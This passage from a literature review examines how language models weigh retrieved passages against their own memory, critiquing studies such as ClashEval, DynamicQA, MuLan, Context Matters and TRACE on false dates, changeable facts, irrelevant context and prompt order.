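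Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, turn this into a general argument. Let π be the share of documents that are right. A method that pays no attention to π has an expected score of

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every document is right and S(0) its score when every document is wrong. This is a straight line. A method that follows documents does well at one end, and one that trusts memory does well at the other. To do as well as possible everywhere, a system has to know roughly how reliable its documents are and adjust.

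In their version of ClashEval, 89 percent of the documents were false. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Using Llama 3.1, their system scored −29.1, better than several rivals. But a method that did not use the document and declined to answer 62 percent of the questions scored −9.5. On the unaltered documents, that method scored 53.9 points lower than their system.

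The paper also argues that the amount of disagreement between memory and document can't show which of them is wrong. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models detected conflicts between documents about 90 percent of the time. Pham Van and Tran tested a method that pushes the model harder toward the document the more the document changes its predictions. When Llama 3.1 knew a fact and the document was false, this method gave a wrong answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when the model simply read the document.

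Years may be a partial exception to this argument, which holds only if a disagreement looks the same whichever source is wrong. When models misdate an event, most of their errors are small, as Wallat and colleagues found for Llama 3.1. A gap of 77 years is therefore probably not an ordinary memory error and gives some reason to suspect the document, while a gap of one year does not.

### Four influences on the outcome

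Recent work has looked more closely at what makes a model choose one source over the other.

**Prior confidence.** Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose an equation for how outside evidence changes an answer. Let q be the model's probabilities before it sees the evidence and p its probabilities afterwards. If the evidence proposes answer v, and y is some other answer, then

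log [p(v) / p(y)] = w · log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ

Here φ is the effect of the evidence, and w is the weight given to the model's earlier view. Under Bayes' rule, w would be 1. The researchers measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic questions, so models gave their earlier view too little weight.

Suppose a model gives 1976 nine times the probability of 1966, and a document saying 1966 multiplies the odds of 1966 by five. If the earlier preference has a weight of 1, the model still prefers 1976, by 9 to 5. With a weight of 0.4, that preference shrinks from 9 to 9^0.4, or about 2.4, and the model prefers 1966 by about two to one.

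The equation also explains why models accept small errors more often. A model that is unsure of a date usually gives nearby years some probability, so it is more likely to accept one of those years from a document than to accept 1899. None of the study's eight subjects was dated facts, though, so this extends the result beyond what was tested. The models also adopted answers that they could reject when asked to check them separately, at rates of 93 to 100 percent in one set of logic problems. A model may therefore use a date from a document even when it can identify that date as wrong.

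How often a fact changes may also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeable facts are harder to correct from context than stable ones.

**Plausibility.** In the *Task Matters* experiment mentioned earlier (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 33.7 percent with a plausible conflicting passage, compared with 71.8 percent with an implausible one. For example, a plausible passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity, while an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. The result agrees with ClashEval's finding that small errors do more damage, and it comes from a model more than a year newer than GPT-4o. But the experiment has only two levels of plausibility, whereas changing a year would allow many sizes of error.

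In ClashEval, a looser prompt that invited GPT-4 to use its own judgment made it follow the document less, especially when it was confident. Fouilhé and colleagues found much larger effects from changes that shouldn't matter. How often Qwen3-14B relied on memory differed by 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt asked for a capital as a question or opened with "Of course, the capital of". Putting unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent in one Pythia model, but lowered it by up to 39 points in the Ministral family. A rate like GPT-4o's 61 percent therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

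The largest effects come from telling the model which source to use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* put one false sentence before a question and changed only the instruction. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 percent, Llama 4 Maverick 51 percent and DeepSeek V3 71 percent.

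### Whether newer models resist better

Without an instruction about which source to trust, the newer models in that study were no more likely to reject false information than those of 2024. When one false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 98 percent of the time. Gaps in GPT-5.5's knowledge explain little of this. Many of the questions were obscure, and it could answer only 62 percent of them correctly without the false sentence. But in a version of the test that included its earlier answer in the prompt, it followed the false sentence on 98 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

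The models did resist the false sentence more when they had given their own answer in an earlier turn and the sentence was then presented as a new source. GPT-5.5 then followed it for 95 percent of the least known subjects and 71 percent of the best known, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95 and 72 percent. ClashEval found the same influence of firm memory, but here it appeared only after the model had already answered.

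The two experiments are too different to compare directly, although these rates look worse than GPT-4o's 61 percent. *ClashEval* used whole excerpts and included many absurd errors, while the later study used a single confident sentence, mostly about films and books. Some models have clearly improved in how they respond to a warning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can ignore a false statement almost completely when the prompt tells them to. The later study did not vary the size of the error, so it can't show whether a newer model would stop believing a date at a smaller shift than GPT-4o did.

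## Whether changeable facts are harder to correct than stable ones

Results from experiments with dates apply to context use in general only if models treat changeable facts much like stable ones. If a passage corrects changeable facts less easily, a test built on them will overstate how often models follow their memory over the context, and if it corrects them more easily, the test will understate it. Two studies from 2024 compared the two kinds of fact and reached opposite conclusions.

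### DynamicQA and its count of edits

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) suspected that a conflict between old and new answers in a model's memory would affect how it responds to a passage. They compared three kinds of fact.

The 2,495 temporal and 2,500 static facts came from an existing set of questions about Wikipedia subjects. A fact counted as temporal if editors had changed it more than once on Wikidata, and as static if they had never changed it. The 694 disputable facts, which depend on one's viewpoint, came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, in places where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back.

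Each question had two versions of a Wikipedia excerpt, one with the original answer and one with a similar name or term replacing it. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered each question without an excerpt and then with each version.

The first measure, semantic entropy, is meant to show how uncertain a model is. Suppose a model says ten times who wrote the screenplay of *The Shining*. "Kubrick" and "Stanley Kubrick" mean the same and form one group, while "Stephen King" forms another. If V is the number of groups and p(g) the total probability of the answers in group g, then

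semantic entropy = −(1/V) · Σ log p(g)

A single group with a probability of 1 scores 0, and two groups with 0.5 each score 0.69. Two groups with 0.9 and 0.1 score 1.20, even though a model that strongly favors one answer is less uncertain than one that is evenly split. Ordinary entropy, which weights each group by its probability, gives 0.33 for this case. The published scores lie between 10 and 19, but the ordinary entropy of ten answers cannot exceed 2.3. The formula uses the raw probability of each exact wording, so a long answer probably raises the score even when the model's uncertainty is low.

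The second measure, the coherent persuasion score, shows how far a passage shifts a model's answers. It compares the probabilities before and after the model sees the passage:

shift = Σ before · log (before / after)

The score averages this shift over all pairs of answer groups. Suppose a model gives Kubrick a probability of 0.9 and King 0.1, and then reads a passage that names King. The shift is 1.76 if the two probabilities switch places, but only 0.04 if they move to 0.8 and 0.2. The score ignores direction, so a passage that names King but pushes the model toward a third writer also counts as persuasive.

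Simple counts are therefore easier to interpret. In the table, "persuaded" means the model switched to the passage's answer, and "stubborn" means it repeated its own answer although the passage gave another.

| Model | Kind of fact | Persuaded | Stubborn | Persuasion score | Semantic entropy, no passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat | Static | 78.4% | 6.2% | 6.87 | 17.7 |
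| | Temporal | 61.0% | 9.4% | 6.59 | 17.4 |
| | Disputable | 63.8% | 9.4% | 5.60 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | Static | 70.5% | 5.4% | 5.86 | 11.5 |
| | Temporal | 51.6% | 7.0% | 5.63 | 11.7 |
| | Disputable | 62.5% | 6.5% | 4.11 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 | Static | 61.5% | 6.9% | 4.16 | 10.4 |
| | Temporal | 44.8% | 7.5% | 3.96 | 11.1 |
| | Disputable | 59.5% | 7.4% | 3.40 | 10.4 |

All three models accepted the passage's answer 17 to 19 percentage points less often for temporal facts than for static ones. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that retrieval will work poorly for the facts that most need updating.

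But stubbornness, where the model keeps its original answer, rose by only 1 to 3 points, so it explains little of this gap. In most of the extra failures, the model changed its answer, but not to the one in the passage. This looks more like difficulty using the passage than reliance on memory. Before seeing any passage, the models also gave the planted answers to temporal questions a lower probability, which would make those answers harder to adopt whether or not the fact had ever changed.

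The models also answered few of the questions correctly from memory. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reran the experiment and found an error in the code that scored closed-book answers. With the error fixed, the three models gave correct closed-book answers for 17 to 23 percent of the static facts and 12 to 18 percent of the temporal ones. In most cases, then, a "persuaded" model had no correct answer to give up and copied the one in the context.

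### Uncertainty, popularity and edits

DynamicQA gives no support to the idea that a model accepts a new answer more readily when it is unsure of its own. For temporal facts in Llama 2, the correlation between semantic entropy and the persuasion score was 0.003. In the other two models it was somewhat stronger, but positive in one and negative in the other. Given the problems with the formula, these results may reflect semantic entropy as a measure more than the effect of uncertainty itself. ClashEval measured confidence differently and found that it did predict whether a model would follow the document.

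Popularity is a rival explanation, since models see well-known facts more often in training and might be harder to correct on them. Marjanović and colleagues estimated popularity from Wikipedia page views. In Llama 2, the subject's popularity had a correlation of only 0.10 with the persuasion score, compared with −0.27 for the number of edits. Even the number of edits accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the score.

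The researchers then used these factors together to predict whether a model would be persuaded or stubborn. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of edits lowered the predicted share of persuaded cases by about 8 points in Llama 2, 7 in Qwen2 and 5 in Mistral. The same increase in the answer's popularity lowered it by 5, 6 and 6 points. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture by one of the researchers, calls changeability the strongest and most consistent sign that a passage will fail to persuade, ahead of popularity, although popularity mattered slightly more in Mistral. The lecture also describes later work by the same group, which found that conflicts are rare in passages from real searches and that artificial conflicts exaggerate how often models reject their context.

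### The opposite result in MuLan

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) sorted facts by the type of relation instead of counting edits. Its dataset has 13 relations that change over time, such as head coach and employer, 12 with a single fixed answer, such as place of birth, and 10 with several fixed answers, such as the countries that border Chile. The last group is a control for the number of answers. In undated training text, one footballer appears with several clubs much as one country appears with several neighbors, so any difference between the changeable relations and those with several fixed answers must have another cause.

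The researchers tested six models with about 7 billion parameters on facts that each model could already recall reliably. They used prompts of the form "Imagine that X. Then...", where X was the fact with a false answer, and counted a success if the model completed the sentence with that answer. Llama 2 Chat succeeded on 52.6 percent of the changeable facts, 39.7 percent of those with one fixed answer and 39.3 percent of those with several. Three other models also succeeded most often on changeable facts. The original LLaMA showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 58.8 percent of the changeable facts and 71.8 percent of those with one fixed answer.

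Some of these comparisons rest on few facts. Falcon's used 136, about 45 of each kind, while Llama 2 Chat's used 2,138. The changeable facts also concerned less famous subjects, which could have made them easier to override. Fierro and colleagues therefore compared subjects of similar fame, and most models still accepted changes to changeable facts more often than to stable ones. But in Llama 2 Chat, the model with the most data, the difference almost vanished for the most famous subjects (42.6 percent for changeable facts and 41.1 percent for facts with one fixed answer).

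"Imagine that" also asks the model to suppose something, whereas a Wikipedia excerpt presents it as true. The two studies' results might differ because of the prompt, the measure or the facts.

### Swapping the datasets

Dey and colleagues first reproduced both original results, then separated these possibilities by running each study's test on the other's facts. The table shows their figures for Llama 2 Chat. Its stable facts are the MuLan facts with one fixed answer.

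| Test | DynamicQA, static | DynamicQA, temporal | MuLan, fixed | MuLan, changeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuaded by a passage | 72.5% | 57.7% | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| Accepted "Imagine that" | 44.3% | 26.6% | 38.7% | 52.4% |

Whether changeable facts are harder to correct depends on the dataset. Under both tests, DynamicQA's temporal facts were harder to change than its static ones, while MuLan's changeable facts were easier to change than its fixed ones. The other models mostly show the same pattern, although for the base version of Llama 2, DynamicQA's two kinds of fact were almost equally hard to change in the "Imagine that" test.

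This makes DynamicQA's labels the most likely explanation. Its temporal and static facts share the same relations, and some of these, such as who directed a film, can't change at all. An edit may correct a mistake or replace one name with a synonym. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had an edit count of 2, just one more than the static facts in the released data. Many of these facts probably can't change in any ordinary sense, and few would make time-sensitive questions. DynamicQA shows that facts with more edits are harder to correct, perhaps because their passages mention several plausible names.

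MuLan defines change better than DynamicQA does, but its comparison is weaker. The answer is a person for 7 of its 13 changeable relations, including head coach and head of government, while its fixed relations mostly have answers such as places and languages. Models might simply accept a new name for a coach more readily than a new birthplace. DynamicQA avoids this problem because it compares facts with the same relation.

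A better test could take one relation, such as head coach, and compare clubs that have had many coaches with clubs that have had few, using only facts that the model knows equally well. None of these studies ran such a test.

Model size also affects one of these results. Across three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, DynamicQA's gap in persuasion stayed at 15 to 18 points. MuLan's difference appeared only in the 4-billion-parameter version (47.4 against 37.7 percent) and was no more than a point in the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether context reliably resolves conflicts over changeable facts. That seems right, and nobody has run either comparison on a large recent model.

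### Do models represent that a fact can change?

A model could treat changeable and stable facts alike when it reads a passage, yet have internal activations that differ between them. Fierro and colleagues tested for such a difference by training a simple classifier on models' activations for sentences such as "The head coach of Rafael Nadal is Carlos Moyá". They trained it on some relations and tested it on others, so it couldn't rely on memorizing which relations change. It distinguished changeable facts from those with several fixed answers 74 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 60 percent for a classifier given only the words of the sentence templates.

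So the activations contain more than the wording of the template. But the classifier used activations from the end of the sentence, where the answer appears. Detecting a person's name there would help it, so it may have identified changeable relations partly by the kinds of answer they tend to have.

The temporal heads that Park and colleagues found also don't show whether changeable facts are harder to correct, because the heads may respond to a time mentioned in the prompt rather than to whether the fact can change.

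A model that has such information does not necessarily use it. Elbadry and colleagues compared a model's activations when it gave outdated answers with its activations when it gave correct answers that had not changed. Removing the difference from Llama 2's activations changed none of 300 answers. They conclude that the difference reflects competition between successive office-holders more than outdatedness itself. Uncertainty was again a poor guide, since 31 percent of the outdated answers were more confident than the typical correct one.

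Models do better when asked directly whether a fact can change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, had 12 models say whether the answers to questions, many of them from real users of a chat assistant, would stay the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores 0.64, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether an answer would change, at between 0.17 and 0.35. A classifier trained on MuLan's facts scored 0.34, well below guessing, so what makes a database relation changeable doesn't fully apply to the questions people ask.

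*How often do Answers Change?* tests a finer judgment with RecencyQA, a dataset of 4,031 questions in 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never do. The dataset also marks whether the rate of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not between them, while the answer to a question about an annual event changes at a constant rate. Language models produced the labels. In a check of 240 questions, the majority view of human annotators matched 76 percent of the rate labels and 78 percent of the labels for dependence on circumstances.

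The best of six models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, chose the right class for 52 percent of the questions and came within one class for 79 percent, so it could roughly estimate how fast answers change. Requiring the exact class is a strict standard when people disagree with about a quarter of the labels.

The researchers also added a short description of the circumstances, and report that this helped when the rate depended on them and often hurt when it was constant. This isn't evidence that context helps with changeable facts and harms stable ones, because the models never answered the questions in this experiment, and a question with a constant rate can have a new answer every year. The harm was also less common than the researchers report. Accuracy rose in 13 of 18 comparisons for constant rates and in 14 of 18 for the others, where the gains were usually larger.

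A harder test gave Gemma the same question under two sets of circumstances that called for different classes. It was right 47 percent of the time under the first and 45 percent under the second, but right under both only 15 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent if the two judgments had been independent. This suggests that Gemma often gave the same estimate of how fast the answer changes under both sets of circumstances.

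## Training models on good, bad and missing passages

Models may handle bad passages poorly because they have had little training on them. They learn mostly from ordinary text, in which questions don't follow search results. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tried to supply that training in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*.

A model is robust to retrieval if relevant passages improve its answers and irrelevant ones do no harm. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not meet the second condition. Without a passage, it correctly named Steve Burton as the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, but it got the question wrong when the prompt included a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper. Random passages lowered its scores by more than 10 points on average.

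The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. They paired each question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or the top result for a different question, with equal probability. They did the same with two sets of questions that take several steps to answer. For comparison, they trained some versions with only top results and others with no passages.

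Training on the mixture helped mainly when the test passages were random. In that case, models trained on the mixture beat those trained on top results by 3.2 points on average. When the test passages were top results, they still led, but by only 0.2 points.

Yoran and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to use relevant passages better and to ignore irrelevant ones. If so, a model trained only on irrelevant passages might learn to ignore all passages, even good ones. Their study did not include such a model, but Schumacher and colleagues trained several.

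### Five kinds of training, four kinds of test

*Context Matters* made questions about time a test of context robustness. Its first version, from June 2024, is about training, and the researchers later added a prompting method. They built two datasets of questions with explicit dates. ContextAQA has 60,000 questions from ArchivalQA, which is based on *New York Times* articles, with 7,500 of them reserved for testing. ContextTQE has 500 questions, with 75 reserved for testing.

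Neither source came with suitable passages, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write them. They gave it each question with its answer, and told it to pretend that the answer was correct and write a Wikipedia-style passage that would help a reader find that answer. They checked 100 of these passages and found three that were not entirely correct. A passage written around a known answer is probably easier to use than a typical search result.

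To make the altered passages, a program replaced every date with a random one. The irrelevant passages were about something else entirely.

Schumacher and colleagues trained eight open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in five ways each: on questions and answers alone, with relevant passages, with altered ones, with irrelevant ones, and on a mixture of all four. They tested each of the 40 trained models under four conditions. The table shows how often Mistral-7B's output contained the right answer on ContextAQA when the question came before the passage.

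| Training | No passage | Relevant | Altered dates | Irrelevant | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 13.8% | 64.0% | 47.6% | 37.0% | 40.6% |
| Questions and answers only | 27.3% | 67.8% | 62.6% | 22.1% | 45.0% |
| Relevant passages | 22.6% | 83.2% | 80.0% | 1.2% | 46.8% |
| Altered passages | 22.6% | 82.5% | 82.2% | 1.2% | 47.1% |
| Irrelevant passages | 25.7% | 22.2% | 20.7% | 25.9% | 23.6% |
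| Mixture | 25.9% | 82.1% | 81.3% | 25.2% | 53.6% |

After training on relevant passages, Mistral answered 22.6 percent of the questions from memory but only 1.2 percent with an irrelevant passage in the prompt. This drop of 21.4 points amounts to about 1,600 of the 7,500 test questions. The model could still give those answers when the passage was absent, so it had not lost the facts. After training on the mixture, it scored 25.9 percent without a passage and 25.2 percent with an irrelevant one. This 0.7-point drop is a net figure, so more than 0.7 percent of individual answers may have changed.

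The table's score of 37.0 percent for the untrained model with irrelevant passages is probably a mistake. It is nearly three times the model's closed-book score, although the model's F1 fell from 11.9 to 3.9.

The mixture cost Mistral only 1.1 points on relevant passages. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the search finds something relevant. If p is the share of questions with a relevant passage and the rest get an irrelevant one, then

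score after relevant training = 83.2p + 1.2(1 − p)

score after mixed training = 82.1p + 25.2(1 − p)

For both this model and Llama 3, the two are equal when p is about 0.96. The mixture is therefore the better choice unless more than about 96 percent of passages are relevant, and few search systems are likely to be that reliable.

### Errors that the passage does not contain

Schumacher and colleagues looked at 200 questions that Llama 3 got right after mixed training but wrong after training on relevant passages. One question was about the college that Tom Heinsohn led to a title in 1954, and the passage given with it was about James Longley, a governor of Maine. The model trained on relevant passages answered "Fordham", while the one trained on the mixture correctly answered "Holy Cross".

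"Fordham" may have come from the model's memory. Heinsohn often spoke of his high school coach, who had played basketball there. The sample includes only questions where mixed training helped, so it can't show any new errors the training introduced.

Yoran and colleagues had also seen errors of this kind. When a low-ranked search result made Llama 2 fail a Google question, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for random passages. So an unrelated passage can make a model answer wrongly even when the passage doesn't contain the wrong answer.

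Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated how this happens in five open models. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". They measured the change in that word's logit, the raw score from which a model calculates probabilities.

| Sentence before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
| --- | --- |
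| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If the logit of "Berlin" drops by 2.3, its odds against a word whose logit is unchanged fall by a factor of about ten. In this example, the longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as a false statement did.

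Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to a small group of attention heads. When the prompt contains an irrelevant sentence, these heads shift some of their attention to it and contribute less support for the right answer. Most of that loss occurs because the question contributes less, and little of it comes from the sentence directly reducing support for "Berlin". This could be how a passage about Maine interferes with a fact about Heinsohn.

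Stopping about ten heads in each model from attending to the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. These heads are largely different from those that models use for helpful passages. That may be why mixed training can remove a distraction with so little downside, although Kukreja and colleagues did not study models trained this way.

### Whether the models learned to ignore

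Training on irrelevant passages seems at first to confirm the explanation by Yoran and colleagues. Given a relevant passage, Llama 3 answered 64.4 percent of the questions correctly before this training and 19.5 percent afterwards, even though GPT-3.5 had written the relevant passages to contain the answers.

But a model that ignored the passage should have matched its closed-book score of 23.9 percent. Mistral also scored lower with a relevant passage (22.2 percent) than with none (25.7 percent). In this kind of training, the passage would rarely contain the right answer, so the models may have learned to avoid names that appear in it. That would make them less likely to give the right answer whenever the passage is good. Schumacher and colleagues did not test this. One could check it by taking the questions a model answers correctly from memory and counting how many it gets wrong when a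 relevant passage is added.

The effect isn't universal either. After the same training, Gemma still answered 55.2 percent of questions correctly with a relevant passage, compared with 7.8 percent from memory.

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with Llama 3 itself. They trained it on passages retrieved for other questions and tested it with five real search results per question. Averaged over four sets of undated questions, its answers exactly matched the reference answers 45.9 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent after training on passages that contained the answer and 34.8 percent without this training. There is no closed-book score, but a model that had learned to ignore its documents probably wouldn't do this well.

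### What the average rewards

Schumacher and colleagues rank the kinds of training by their average score on the four tests. This favours the mixture, because only it includes all four conditions. For Mistral, nearly nine-tenths of the mixture's lead over training on relevant passages comes from the test with irrelevant passages.

The altered passages are a bigger problem, because they usually still contain the expected answer. After mixed training, Mistral scored 81.3 percent with these passages and 25.9 percent from memory. It must have taken its answer from a passage with scrambled dates on at least 55 percent of the questions, so the score doesn't show that it can resist an error.

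The average score penalizes a model for treating a passage as irrelevant when its dates do not fit the question, as the rule of Li and colleagues would require. Such a model would fall back on memory and score about 26 percent on the altered passages. If its other scores matched Mistral's, its average would drop from 53.6 to about 40 percent, below that of the model trained only on relevant passages.

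However, some of the altered passages may still justify the expected answer. The instructions to GPT-3.5 include a sample passage for the question of which film won seven Oscars in 1994. The passage states that *Schindler's List* won seven at the 66th Academy Awards and gives the dates of its premiere and release, but never mentions 1994. Changing those dates would leave the evidence for the answer intact, so a careful reader would still give it.

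Training on altered passages could make a model worse at other tasks. It rewards the model for giving the name in the passage regardless of the dates, but in a list of prime ministers with their terms, the dates are the only way to choose the right name. The study did not test models on lists like this.

The results for GPT-3.5, a stronger model, also undermine the case for special training. Schumacher and colleagues write that no average passed 50 percent except after mixed training. But in their own table, GPT-3.5 averages 53.5 percent with no extra training, almost the same as the best result, Mistral's 53.6. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 4.5 points. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-3.5, because it wrote the passages itself and its low F1 suggests long answers, which have more chances to contain the right words.

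GPT-3.5 had the highest average on ContextTQE, 78.5 percent. Results on this dataset support few firm conclusions, because each of its 75 test questions is worth 1.3 points and two tables in the paper give different scores for the same trained Mistral model.

These results don't depend on the questions being about time. Yoran and colleagues had already found that mixed training helps on ordinary questions. *Context Matters* has no set of undated questions for comparison, so it can't show whether dates make the benefit larger or smaller.

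### Question first or passage first

Schumacher and colleagues also report that models did better when the question came before the passage. After mixed training, Mistral averaged 53.6 percent with the question first and 49.2 percent with the passage first. Llama 3 scored 51.4 and 45.3 percent, and Gemma 49.3 and 46.0 percent.

These figures don't compare the two orders fairly, because the researchers seem to have trained every model with the question first. Eight models trained in five ways make up all 40 trained models, so none are left that were trained with the passage first. The passage-first test would then measure how well the training carries over to an unfamiliar layout. Other Mistral scores support this interpretation.

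| Training | Passage in the test | Question first | Passage first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant passages | Irrelevant | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| Irrelevant passages | Relevant | 22.2% | 48.5% |
| Mixture | Irrelevant | 25.2% | 16.1% |

In the first row, the score is far lower when the question comes first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that order made irrelevant text easier to ignore. In all three rows, the habit the model learned in training was stronger in the layout it had trained on, whether the habit was useful or harmful. This might also explain why Ding and colleagues' Llama 3 kept using its documents. It appears to have trained with one passage per question, so a test prompt with five may have been too different for the habit to apply.

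The models without extra training are a better guide. Llama 3 did slightly better with the passage first than with the question first, at 39.7 percent against 38.9. Gemma also did better with the passage first, at 34.1 percent against 26.3. Mistral did better with the question first, but only because of the doubtful 37.0 percent.

Two later papers make opposite recommendations about where to put the question, both on the grounds that these models process text from left to right. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue for putting it first. If a document comes first, the model has to process it before it processes the question. It must then judge the relevance of the whole document while it processes the few words of the question.

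Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, argue for putting the passage first. They tested 21 open models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. With the passage first, the models chose the right option 69.3 percent of the time. With the question and options first, they chose it 54.5 percent of the time, about as often as with no passage. In the second order, the model processes the options before the passage, so its representations of the options can't include anything from the passage.

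Three checks support this explanation. The gap almost vanished in older models, such as BERT, that process text in both directions at once. In the better order, accuracy fell to 42.5 percent when Ok and Lee blocked the options from drawing on the passage. In the worse order, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

The effect also appeared when the models had to write their own answers. With one useful passage and four distracting ones, scores were about 15 points higher when the question came last. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, scored 87.4 percent on the multiple-choice questions when the passage came first and 75.5 percent when it came last. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gap shrank from about 12 points to 2.

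Ok and Lee always included a passage with the information needed, so they measured how well models find and use evidence. Their results don't show which order is better when every passage is irrelevant and the model has to rely on memory. Liu and colleagues' argument might still hold in that case. A prompt could also put the question on both sides of the passage, much as Ok and Lee repeated the options. Keeping the order fixed matters when comparing tests of context use, since changing it can alter a score by more than many training methods do.

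### Training newer models

The models in *Context Matters* date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help. Ding and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training passages. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the best method scored 14.7 percent higher than the worst with Llama 2, but only 4.4 percent higher with Llama 3. Training Llama 3 on the mixture designed by Yoran and colleagues gave an average score of 47.8 percent over four datasets, slightly below the 49.2 percent from training on the top search result alone. Top results already include both good and bad passages, so they may be a natural mixture.

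Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic about ordinary fine-tuning, because teaching a model to filter out noise could disturb the way it reads useful text. A model gives each word of a document an attention score, and the word's share of attention grows exponentially with that score. To filter out noise, training has to lower the scores of irrelevant words, but the same adjustment also affects the relevant ones. If it raises one relevant word's score by 0.7 more than another's, the first word's attention relative to the second roughly doubles. Liu and colleagues propose a non-linear function that separates relevant words from irrelevant ones while keeping the adjustments to relevant words similar.

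The argument is about a single attention head. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one head could filter while another reads, but they doubt that fine-tuning changes a model enough to divide the work this way. Yet Mistral lost only 1.1 points on relevant passages after mixed training, so the conflict between filtering and reading seems small when a passage is either wholly useful or wholly unrelated. It could be larger when a single document contains both useful and unrelated text.

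*Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that irrelevant text also shortens the reasoning of models that reason at length before they answer. The researchers gave an open reasoning model further training on examples padded with irrelevant text, then tested it on mathematics problems with 16,000 or 32,000 tokens of such text. The length of its reasoning became much more stable. Length is only an indirect measure of quality, but the result suggests that this kind of training helps reasoning models too.

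Wrong passages are harder to train for than irrelevant ones, because a model has to use a passage when it is right and reject a similar one when it is false. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, developed a method called TRACE for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a passage, which shows what it remembers.
2. It answers again with a passage while a stronger model criticizes its answers, for up to five rounds.
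3. The researchers label each case according to whether memory, the passage or both supported the right answer. They drop the cases in which neither did.
4. Training raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones from the debate.

The debate happens only during training, so it doesn't slow down the finished model. The table gives exact-match scores on single-step questions. "Correct" and "wrong" describe the passages, and the first row shows closed-book scores on the same two sets of questions.

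| Method | Qwen 2.5, correct | Qwen 2.5, wrong | Llama 3.1, correct | Llama 3.1, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No passage | 31.7% | 32.3% | 39.9% | 42.7% |
| Passage, no extra training | 74.4% | 11.3% | 76.4% | 24.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 22.0% | 73.8% | 35.9% |
| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 91.9% | 44.9% |

Without extra training, false passages lowered Qwen's score by 21 points and Llama's by 18. After training with TRACE, both models scored slightly higher with a false passage than they originally had with none, and they used correct passages better. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. It did much better on a set of medical questions with mostly irrelevant passages, where it raised both models above their original scores without passages, and TRACE added only 2.5 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama.

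Some of the gain from TRACE comes from training models to finish their answers, which has little to do with choosing between sources. Fine-tuned models sometimes stopped too early, giving "First" where the answer was "First Lady of the United States". Removing this part of the training lowered Qwen's average from 65.5 to 61.4 percent, while removing the debate lowered it only to 62.8.

Llama's score after TRACE is suspiciously high on questions whose passages contradict each other. Llama answered 32.1 percent of these questions correctly from memory. If it chose correctly whenever it knew the answer and guessed between two candidates otherwise, it would score about 66 percent. It scored 61.2 percent with the passages and no extra training, and 92.6 percent after TRACE. The model may be better at recognizing a right answer than at recalling it. It may also have learned some regularity in how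 the benchmark presents false statements, such as their wording or position, which would not help it with false statements from other sources.

Training on false dates would carry the same risk. Replacing each date at random can place a film's awards decades before its premiere, and a model could learn to spot such contradictions without any memory of when the events happened. Moving all the dates in a passage by the same number of years would preserve their order and spacing, so the model would have to compare them with its memory.

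## Checking a passage before answering from it

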